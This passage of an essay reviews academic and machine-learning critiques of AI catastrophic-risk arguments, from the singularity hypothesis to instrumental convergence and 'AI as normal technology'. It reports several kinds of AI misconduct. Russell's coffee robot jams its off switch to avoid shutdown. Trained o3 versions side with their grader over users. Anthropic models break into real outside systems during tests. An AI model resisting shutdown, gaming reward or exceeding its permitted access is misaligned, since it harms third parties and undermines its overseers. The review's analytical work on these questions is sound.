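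This describes his paper accurately, but the argument depends heavily on the starting assumption that accelerating growth is extraordinary. Thorstad told Sevilla that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed, because growth rates have risen over history. Each is right about a different period. Davidson reports that growth at the frontier has been constant for 150 years, while world growth has accelerated over 10,000 years. Whether an explosion seems extraordinary depends on which record we take as normal, and Thorstad doesn't give a reason for preferring the shorter one.

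Thorstad was more convincing when he said that he had written about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Harris clarified the distinction in the comments, pointing out that AI might do most of the world's paid work without being able to overpower everybody. But Thorstad also told Sevilla to leave the economics to professional economists, who he said were mostly skeptical. Some economists have since taken up the question. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the economist Anton Korinek, models several industries whose discoveries help one another. Automating research in one industry makes research in the others more productive. Better chips, for example, help people write better software. This makes explosive growth more likely than it looks from any one industry alone.

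Another commenter disputed the bottleneck argument. If AI developers run short of data, they can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. If they run short of new algorithms, they can train larger models. Thorstad's nine-tenths example assumes that nothing can replace the slow component. This objection weakens the bottleneck argument but doesn't defeat it, because some things, such as the time needed to build a power station, are hard to replace.

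A third reader asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of an intelligence explosion already under way. The question is reasonable, because demanding extraordinary evidence is unhelpful if nobody knows what would count. Measurements of *r* would be one answer.

### The weak and strong versions

In 2025, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, by then at the research group Forethought, wrote the most direct academic reply. They distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, AI progress keeps accelerating, as in the top row of the table. In the weak version, AI makes research much faster, but progress need not keep accelerating afterward. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying.

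Suppose that AI capability doubles every 12 months, and that automating AI research makes the research ten times as fast but never any faster. Capability then doubles about every five weeks and grows a thousandfold in a year. Governments and safety researchers would have one year to respond to progress that would otherwise have taken ten. Thorstad's example of a bottleneck, in which one tenth of the work can't be sped up, rules out a speed-up of more than tenfold. It therefore refutes the strong version of the hypothesis but barely affects this weak version.

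Thorstad fairly accuses such defenders of having backpedaled, but whether the weak version is true matters more for judging whether AI is dangerous. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar compromise, concluding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change what AI can do quickly enough to matter for safety.

But a one-off speed-up has to be large and last long enough for AI to overtake us. A tenfold speed-up that ended after two months because the easy discoveries had run out wouldn't advance AI much. So Thorstad's second reason still applies to the weak version, even if his objections to accelerating growth don't.

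Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version with data and a mathematical model. They assume that doubling computing power doubles the effective number of AI researchers. When Kirk-Giannini posted a draft for comment, one reader doubted this, arguing that running two copies of an AI isn't like hiring two people with different training, and that a company staffed by copies of one engineer would have all of that engineer's blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies can work on different problems and learn different things, and that employers who hire more people have to settle for less talented ones, whereas every copy is as good as the original.

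To include this objection in the model, suppose an AI that is twice as capable does only 1.74 times as much useful research instead of twice as much. With *r* at 1.2, the second doubling now takes 12.3 months instead of 10.7, and progress slows instead of speeding up. A modest amount of duplicated thinking therefore prevents an explosion when *r* is only slightly above 1, but not when *r* is 5.

The data don't settle which case we are in. The draft cited an estimate of *r* for programs that solve linear programming problems, which means finding the best plan under a set of limits. The estimate's 90% interval, corrected after a reader noticed a misprint in the lower end, runs from 0.82 to 2.42. That range includes both values at which progress would slow down and values at which it would explode.

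### Evidence from AI development

Thorstad wrote before AI did much AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had published an account of how it used AI to speed up its research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of new dangers from faster progress and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

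A company can automate a lot of its research without speeding it up much. If AI agents instantly finished half of the tasks and people did the other half at their old pace, research would only double in speed. This is an example of Thorstad's bottleneck, which would shrink if the agents learned to do more of the tasks.

The effect of better research is also difficult to separate from the effect of more hardware. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. With computing capacity growing that fast, progress could stay steady despite severe diminishing returns, and faster progress wouldn't prove that AI was improving itself. AI now contributes to the research, as both versions of the hypothesis require. Confirming the strong version would also require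 evidence that progress is accelerating by more than the extra hardware explains.

Thorstad's suggestion that algorithms might already be near their best because people had worked on them for so long looks weak. Yudkowsky gave an early counterexample from chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, was rated about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 on hardware about a fifth as fast.

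People had been writing chess programs for decades before Deep Blue, so a long history of work on an algorithm is poor evidence that it is near its limit. But chess is a single case. Even with much better software, AI developers would still have to wait for chips and power stations.

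## What machine learning academics objected to

Machine learning researchers have mostly answered the classic argument in newspapers, magazines and blog posts, where there is little room to lay out an argument premise by premise. Philosophers such as Thorstad usually accept most of the classic argument and attack one step, whereas machine learning researchers start from what AI systems are like or how new technology spreads. Some of their objections contradict each other.

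### Drives that nobody built in

Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was also Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that AI won't try to survive or dominate unless somebody gives it the urge. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a short Scientific American article, they say we associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Female Asian elephants are also intelligent, but they cooperate without clear hierarchies. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored it, and AI never went through that process.

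LeCun and Zador add that intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't supply them, so AI can serve whatever goals we set. This is very close to the orthogonality thesis. They accept this first thesis of the classic argument but reject the second.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who directs an AI safety center at Berkeley, replied in a Facebook thread that a forum user preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, with probability *p*, but the robot has a button that disables the person. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, it gets 1. Pressing is therefore best whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody programmed the robot to fear death. Russell made the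 same point about machines in general when he wrote that "it’s hard to achieve objectives if you’re dead" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, also from 2019.

LeCun answered that leaving out safeguards would be like building a car without brakes. We can add a safeguard to the example by making the robot lose *c* whenever it presses the button. It then leaves the person alone if *c* is larger than *p*. If the person has a 1% chance of interfering, a penalty worth 2% of a cup of coffee is enough. So a designer who thinks of the button can deal with it by adding a small penalty.

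But if the robot can also jam its own off switch, it gets the full 1 without hurting anybody, because the penalty doesn't cover jamming. Zador similarly suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around the switch instead of killing people. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many such caveats to write each one into the objective.

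So self-preservation follows from having a goal, unless something else in the goal outweighs it. Russell had proved that some objectives are dangerous, and LeCun had pointed out that others are safe. Alexander Turner later complained in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given the objectives an AI might have.

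Zador made a better objection. He compared killing people to protect a coffee delivery with solving X + Y = 4 using 642 and −638, which works but isn't a natural choice. A robot that isn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, and one that is all-powerful has countless other options. This is a good reason to doubt that extinction follows from instrumental convergence, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people would lose control, as the forcefield example shows.

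LeCun also thought people would correct bad objectives as problems appeared, and mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who moderated much of the debate, wrote that a badly chosen objective did limited and local damage when agents were weak, but that more powerful agents can exploit its gaps more easily and do more harm, which leaves less time to react. He suspected the two sides disagreed because LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem and Russell wouldn't. Bengio was hopeful at the time and treated it as a research problem. He has since become one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could endanger civilization.

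### What current models do

In the same thread, LeCun said that the AI systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then carried out their tasks without reference to the objective. This is a serious problem for Russell's example, in which an agent works out the best way to get its reward. Turner raised a related objection to his own theorems three years later. But LeCun inferred that such systems could not depart from their trained behavior, and this can now be tested on much more capable systems.

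In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. So a system can come out of training with some regard for what earns reward, even though its makers would rather it served its users.

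LeCun and Zador explain animal instincts as products of selection. Training is also a kind of selection, since it strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, will favor strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. That looks a little like instrumental convergence, except that training selects the strategy, so the model doesn't have to reason about what its goals require. A survival instinct might be slower to appear because staying switched on is rarely rewarded in training. This could change if AI systems begin to copy themselves and compete. According to Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), two biologists and an AI researcher think that evolvable AI might pose risks long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

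In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The models behaved more like Russell's coffee robot than like the Terminator, since the harm came from pursuing an assigned task. Unlike the robot, they had been given a reason to think nobody would get hurt.

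This evidence is enough to reject the broad claim that AI will have only the tendencies its makers intend. It is much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because a model could try to please its grader, or pursue a task recklessly, without trying to survive or gain resources. The results also don't show whether a model would go as far as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

### Common sense

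Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, doubts that a machine could be superintelligent and have as little common sense as the one in Russell's example, a climate control system that decides to restore carbon dioxide levels by reducing the human population to zero. In a New York Times opinion piece, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), she argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that we can't easily separate its reasoning from its emotions, desires and sense of self. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives along with its other abilities, by living in human society, so engineers couldn't simply insert them.

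Her argument has roughly this form:

1. General intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgment.
2. A machine with those qualities wouldn't kill everyone to fix the climate.
3. Therefore a generally intelligent machine wouldn't kill everyone to fix the climate.

A machine with "values" could be one that understands our values or one that shares them. If it only has to understand them, the first premise is plausible but the second isn't, because con artists need excellent social judgment and use it to rob people. If it has to share them, the second premise is plausible, but con artists are a counterexample to the first. Mitchell admits she can't prove her view of intelligence.

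Russell answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He wrote that the machine may know its plan causes problems for people, but those problems are "none of its concern". His answer assumes that the machine has a fixed objective, which Mitchell denies. Häggström made the same assumption in his reply to Müller and Cannon about reflecting on goals.

Anthropic's security incidents are some evidence against Mitchell's claim, because models skilled enough to break into other organizations' systems showed poor judgment about whether they should. She could reply that the models aren't yet generally intelligent in her sense, but then her claim would be less reassuring, because a machine might be dangerous without being generally intelligent.

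Mitchell also doubts that a machine could combine humanlike thought with a computer's speed and precision. She cites Douglas Hofstadter's guess that a thinking computer might be bad at adding, just as we can't use our neurons' fast calculations to add up a grocery bill. Language models do make mistakes in arithmetic without tools, so Hofstadter was partly right. But they can run a calculator program, which for practical purposes gives them the combination Mitchell doubted.

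### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017, and Yudkowsky answered it nearly line by line nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argues that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, environment and culture. He says that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak. He concludes that improving the brain alone won't achieve much, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt won't increase its output.

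He goes further and says that general intelligence doesn't exist, relying on the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a coin has come up heads twice and we have to guess the third flip. Of the eight possible sequences of three flips, two start with two heads, and one of these ends in heads and the other in tails. If all eight are equally likely, neither guess is better. But if the coin may be biased and every degree of bias is equally likely, the probability of another head after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is 3/4 here. Learning from the earlier flips now improves the guess. Our world has plenty of patterns, as Yudkowsky points out, so the theorem doesn't prevent one mind from being better than another at nearly everything that matters.

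Chollet also notes that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains are nearly the same, and that we can't judge whether humans can build a rocket from the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build one. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which started with no human games, played against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about Go.

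This refutes Chollet's general claim but not the whole objection. AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as its training required because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, but a machine used to discover a drug has to wait for cells to grow. Yudkowsky partly allows for this. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but got no new physics or biology experiments, their progress might speed up only fiftyfold. By the arithmetic of Thorstad's bottleneck, that means about 2% of the work can't be sped up, though ten years of progress would still take only about ten weeks.

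Chollet wrote as early as 2012 that scientific progress had been linear even though the resources behind it grew exponentially. Thorstad later made a similar argument about growth. Yudkowsky accepts Chollet's claim for recent history but blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect a single AI to have. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky measures how much of the slowdown comes from bureaucracy and how much from harder problems.

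### The missing route to extinction

In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then asked how that extinction would happen. They say one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the climate or habitat, and that greater intelligence isn't the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants is thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped to kill off three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

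They find that AI currently fits none of these cases. It doesn't compete with us for resources, because we supply its electricity and chips. It can't physically hunt us, and its carbon emissions are small compared with those of construction and transport. A superintelligent machine would presumably recognize that it depends on us and want to keep us alive.

That last step assumes the machine would want to go on existing and would protect whatever it needs to survive. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, which LeCun and Zador reject. If they are right, depending on us gives the machine no reason to protect us.

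AI's dependence on people is also temporary. Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligent AI might decide to get rid of people if machines could run everything from mines to chip factories. They expect reaching that point to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene. Their argument is therefore mainly about how soon extinction could happen, and it barely addresses loss of control. They compare AI's need for humans to our need for plants that produce oxygen, but we depend on plants without giving them control over anything.

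Some machine learning academics also compare worrying about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. The comparison is fair to anyone who relies on infinite stakes. But it isn't fair to Carlsmith, because he put the risk above 10%, which is high enough to care about even if the stakes are finite.

### From capability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed of these objections in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power, and say the slippery word "superintelligence" has made it hard to think clearly about either. A system can be extremely capable but have little power to affect the world.

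Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap with a theory of how inventions spread. In an example from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, researchers develop language models, companies build them into code editors, individuals use these to make simple apps, and eventually software becomes highly personalized. Each of these four stages takes time. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, and that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology. They think people can use these delays to control the risks. They aren't very worried about self-improvement, because an AI can't remove external limits by improving its own design.

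This is a strong argument about the economy. A hospital, for example, won't reorganize overnight because a better model has come out. The argument is less convincing about loss of control, because a system that ignores its instructions can do harm before customers adopt it. Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, contrary to the guide's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. The damage was limited, but the causal chain was much shorter than the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first.

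Narayanan and Kapoor did make a testable prediction. They don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but it will have failed if the bots pull clearly ahead in the next few rounds.

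### Earlier versions

| Objection | Closest earlier version | Public by | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and Zador: a drive to dominate must be built in | Critics whom Muehlhauser answered for assuming that harmful AI needs malice | 2015 | Restatement |
| LeCun: designers will add safeguards | Goertzel: people will build and teach AI, so its mind won't be random | 2010 | Restatement |
| Zador: killing people is rarely the best way to protect a goal | Bostrom: strong rivals may make expansion unprofitable | 2012 | New weakness |
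| Mitchell: general intelligence includes common sense and values | Yampolskiy: the "singularity paradox" | 2012 | Restatement |
| Chollet: intelligence depends on body and culture | Hanson: progress comes from the whole economy | 2008 | New weakness |
| Chollet: bottlenecks slow self-improvement | Yudkowsky: the "intelligence fizzle" | 2013 | Restatement |
| Richards and colleagues: extinctions rarely depend on intelligence | Grace: humans rule animals through society, not individual intelligence | 2022 | New weakness |
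| Richards and colleagues: AI depends on people | Grace: people could withhold money, rights and trust | 2022 | Restatement |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: capability isn't power | Grace: power comes mostly from society | 2022 | Restatement |

Some of these labels are debatable. Bostrom had already noticed that rivals matter, so only Zador's point about the many alternatives to killing is clearly new. Chollet's point about culture overlaps with Hanson's view, but Hanson was explaining where progress comes from, not what intelligence is, as Chollet was.

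Outsiders made two of these objections first. Chollet wrote in 2017 that a smart human raised in the jungle is just a hairless ape, five years before Grace compared a Stone Age genius with an average American. Zador doubted in 2019 that a coffee robot would find killing everyone worth the risk, and Grace doubted in 2022 that most goals would make a takeover worthwhile. Grace developed both points much further and warned that she hadn't reviewed the literature. Still, a reader who started with her list would wrongly conclude that the academics were repeating an insider.

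### How well researchers know the arguments

Yampolskiy thought many critics were ignorant of the literature. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI to test this. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten responded. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

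Only 21% said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63%, and 70% of the academics, had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper's abstract mistakenly states that just 21% had heard of the term. At least 37% had, since that many knew at least a little about it. More respondents, 47%, knew the "AI alignment problem" well or fairly well.

People can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. On a 1 to 5 scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35, so the academics as a group didn't share LeCun and Zador's view. The two groups disagreed far more about whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, with safety researchers averaging 1.29 and academics 2.93.

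Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, whose answers alone would produce some correlation. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

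Field also asked participants to read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, we might expect a larger effect, though a five-minute reading is a weak test.

Longer conversations seem to have more effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the arguments, according to the *AI Risk Discussions* website. *Draft quantitative analysis* reports that 76% had heard of AI safety in some form and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, and people may exaggerate such effects to please an interviewer.

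Gates's participants disagreed about whether AI would have instrumental reasons to protect itself. Those who rejected the argument most often said that designers wouldn't choose an objective that produced such reasons, which is also LeCun's answer to Russell. They had heard the argument before they answered, so at least some of the skepticism doesn't come from ignorance of it. A reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* likewise thought that many of the researchers knew the arguments well, and that it was the AI safety field that wasn't listening.

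## Who counts as an outsider, and how independent the criticisms were

The AI risk field paid or hosted most of the philosophers who criticized its arguments, so it makes little sense to treat them as outsiders and ask whether they found weaknesses that insiders had missed. The question does make sense for the machine learning researchers, most of whom have no known ties to the field.

### Ties between the critics and the field

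Gallow worked at the Australian Catholic University when he wrote *Instrumental Divergence*, but he was also a 2023 philosophy fellow of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). He posted a draft on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, to get comments. In the published version, he thanks eleven people by name, and ten of them appear on CAIS's page about the fellowship. One is Dan Hendrycks, who founded the center.

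Thorstad's affiliation changed between papers. He worked at the Global Priorities Institute in November 2022, when he first made his article on the singularity public, but he was at Vanderbilt by November 2024, when the institute published his working paper on power-seeking theorems. He was therefore a hybrid critic of the singularity hypothesis but an outside academic when he criticized the theorems. This difference is easy to miss for anyone who relies on the journal version of the singularity article, which came out eighteen months after the first public version.

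The Global Priorities Institute itself is a borderline case. In its research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute described AI as a new focus area and said it was just as interested in careful work against the case for catastrophe as in work for it. Thorstad also co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, which includes a version of the Carlsmith argument he later criticized.

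The paper on the timing problem also has links to the institute. Southan, who posts on the forum as Rhyss, wrote that all three authors belonged to a reading group led by the philosopher Adam Bales. Thorstad used Bales's three kinds of disempowerment in 2024.

Müller's ties are looser. He ran his expert survey with Bostrom years before he and Cannon published their article criticizing the orthogonality thesis, and he spoke to the CAIS fellows two years after it. Neither was a post, fellowship or grant that supported the article, so he still counts as an outside academic.

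A critic can also have a link to the field through a journal editor. The CAIS fellows created a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Hendrycks edited it with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who held a CAIS fellowship in 2023, according to Rutgers University. The fellowship's page mentions $50,000 for a workshop but no payment for the journal issue. *Philosophical Studies* accepted the timing problem paper for a different special issue, on superintelligent robots. Gordon's *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots* (2025) names David Gunkel as co-editor, invites papers from any philosophical perspective, and mentions no funder.

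### Three definitions of an outsider

We could define an outsider by employer, as someone whose main job isn't at an organization that studies catastrophic AI risk. We could also use funding, which separates an outside academic from a hybrid critic. Or we could use belief, and count people who have publicly doubted that the risk is as large as the leading defenders of the risk arguments say.

The table applies each definition to the main critics from outside the AI risk institutes and to some hybrid critics. A "yes" under funding means only that no support from the field is known.

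| Critic | Outsider by employer? | Outsider by funding? | Outsider by belief? | Most original contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2010 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | New weakness |
| Loosemore, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restatement |
| Goertzel, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | New weakness |
| Chollet, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | New weakness |
| LeCun and Zador, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | New weakness |
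| Mitchell, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restatement |
| Müller and Cannon, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Sharpening |
| Thorstad, 2022 | Unclear | No | Yes | Sharpening |
| Gallow, 2023 | Yes | No | Unclear | Sharpening |
| Richards and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | New weakness |
| Sharadin, 2024 | Yes | No | Unclear | Sharpening |
| Thorstad, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sharpening |
| Southan and colleagues, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | New weakness |
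| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restatement |
| **New weaknesses from clear outsiders** | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | |
| **Sharpenings from clear outsiders** | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | |

The count of new weaknesses hardly depends on how we define an outsider, because Chollet, Zador, and Richards and colleagues are outsiders by every definition. If we go by funding, two cases become doubtful. The more important is Goertzel's point that nobody will pick an AI's mind at random, which is among the most successful objections to the classic argument. He published it in 2010, the year he advised the Singularity Institute. The other is the timing problem, an objection that probably fails anyway.

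The definition of an outsider matters much more for the five contributions that sharpened existing criticisms. Most of the philosophers who turned loose suspicions into proofs or precise arguments had university jobs, but three of the five contributions came from people with a post or fellowship connected to the field. So the field deserves some credit for the academic work that most improved on insiders' criticisms.

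The support went to people on different sides. While Gallow was arguing that instrumental convergence is mostly false, Kirk-Giannini and another CAIS fellow, Simon Goldstein, were arguing that AI agents built on language models reduce the risk of catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini later defended the singularity hypothesis against Thorstad. This doesn't rule out bias in what the field funds, but it shows that accepting the funding didn't commit anyone to a conclusion.

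Belief is the least useful way to define an outsider. If outsiders are people who doubt the risk, they are skeptical by definition, and we can't learn anything from their skepticism. This definition would also make Garfinkel an outsider, even though he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Thorstad reports that two prominent advocates of reducing existential risk, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and 3% respectively. Garfinkel's estimate was lower than both.

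Someone can reject an argument for AI risk without doubting the risk itself. Sharadin criticized Bostrom's argument, but he also wrote an op-ed called "Most AI Research Shouldn't be Publicly Released".

Defining outsiders by funding is most useful to a legislator or donor who wonders whether the field can be trusted to criticize itself, because it separates criticism the field funded from criticism it did not.

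### Why independent discovery counts for more

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an argument has a certain flaw. A careful reader will report the flaw 60% of the time if it is real, and will mistakenly report it 20% of the time if it isn't. A report is three times as likely if the flaw is real, so one report should raise our confidence that the flaw is real to 75%.

If another reader finds the same flaw without having heard of the first report, the odds triple again to nine to one, and our confidence rises to 90%. If this reader copies the report, our confidence should stay at 75%.

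Most repetition is somewhere in between, as when a reader hears an objection, thinks it over and then endorses it. Suppose such readers endorse 90% of correct objections and 60% of wrong ones, because a plausible objection is easy to accept. An endorsement then raises the odds that the objection is right by half, to 4.5 to one, or about 82%. A philosopher who checks a forum objection and repeats it therefore adds some evidence, but less than one who discovers it independently.

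Even people who never read each other can make the same mistake if they learned from the same sources. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, each wrongly assumed in their calculations that the effort behind Moore's law was constant. If two critics learned the same simplified picture of AI from Bostrom's book, their agreement is weaker evidence than the 90% in the example suggests.

### Who cites whom

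The reference lists of four papers show which insiders the philosophers cited and which earlier critics they left out.

| Paper | Some of the insiders it cites | Earlier criticism it doesn't cite |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad, 2022, on the singularity | Yudkowsky, Davidson, Roodman | Hanson, Chollet, Christiano, Garfinkel |
| Gallow, 2024, on random desires | Yudkowsky, Soares, Carlsmith | Goertzel, Shah, Garfinkel, Grace |
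| Thorstad, 2024, on the theorems | Carlsmith, Hubinger, Soares | Garfinkel, Grace's list of counterarguments, the forum dispute over Turner's theorems |
| Thorstad, 2026, on power-seeking | Carlsmith, Cotra, Soares | The same three, plus Goertzel, Loosemore, and Müller and Cannon |

The philosophers mostly cite insiders who defended the case for risk and leave out insiders who criticized it. The format of the criticism can't fully explain this, because Thorstad's 2026 paper cites a report that Ajeya Cotra posted on the Alignment Forum and one of his own blog posts. It also cites Katja Grace, but only for her surveys of AI researchers. Sharadin, who credits Grace's list, is an exception.

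Gallow begins by setting aside two "fair concerns" about Bostrom's argument: that an intelligent machine might have no desires, and that its desires won't be random. Shah, Ngo and Grace had already raised versions of the first concern, and Goertzel and Garfinkel had raised versions of the second. Gallow credits nobody for either, but he doesn't present them as new.

### What a missing citation can't show

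A critic may know of an earlier objection without citing it, so a missing citation doesn't prove that they found the objection independently. In 2024, Thorstad credited three earlier critics with the wise fool problem, but his 2026 paper cites none of them.

Readers of Gallow's draft objected to his independence condition, and he answered comments in the same discussion. The published paper keeps the condition and doesn't cite the discussion.

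Ideas also spread through conversation. Gallow responds to the suggestion that a superintelligent machine could acquire resources easily, which he attributes only to "some" people in conversation. He also presented the work at EAGxMelbourne, a conference for effective altruists. Someone at such a conference may raise an objection that first appeared on a forum years earlier, without either person in the conversation knowing where it came from.

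The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute lists Grace's counterarguments along with Thorstad's singularity paper and Gallow's draft. So somebody at the institute knew about her counterarguments, but that isn't evidence that Thorstad had read them.

Reference lists can also contain mistakes. Thorstad's 2026 paper cites "Turner and Schneider 2020" among the follow-ups to Alexander Turner's theorems, but the work listed under that name is a chapter on brain enhancement by Cody Turner and Susan Schneider. The citation appears to confuse the two Turners.

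Thorstad's 2022 paper cites Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the intelligence explosion, but only as an example of research on the subject and a source for the classic argument. The same report contains two of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt. He may have worked out those reasons himself or taken them from economists, whom he cites for much of his evidence. But since he knew of the report, we can't count his agreement with it as an independent discovery.

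### Where the dates help

Chollet and Zador each made a point that Grace listed several years later, so neither could have taken it from her. Grace hadn't reviewed the literature, so she plausibly came up with both points independently. But both were already circulating among insiders, through MIRI's reply to Chollet and the forum's copy of Zador's exchange with Russell.

The best evidence for independent discovery comes from two hybrid critics, Thorstad and Gallow, who each distinguished the means that would help an agent reach its goals from the means it would actually pursue. Thorstad did so in a blog post on June 3, 2023, and CAIS announced Gallow's draft on June 14. Gallow probably didn't get the distinction from Thorstad, because eleven days is very little time to turn an idea from a blog post into a long paper with proofs. Both could still have got it from someone else, such as Grace,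 who had made a similar point ten months earlier.
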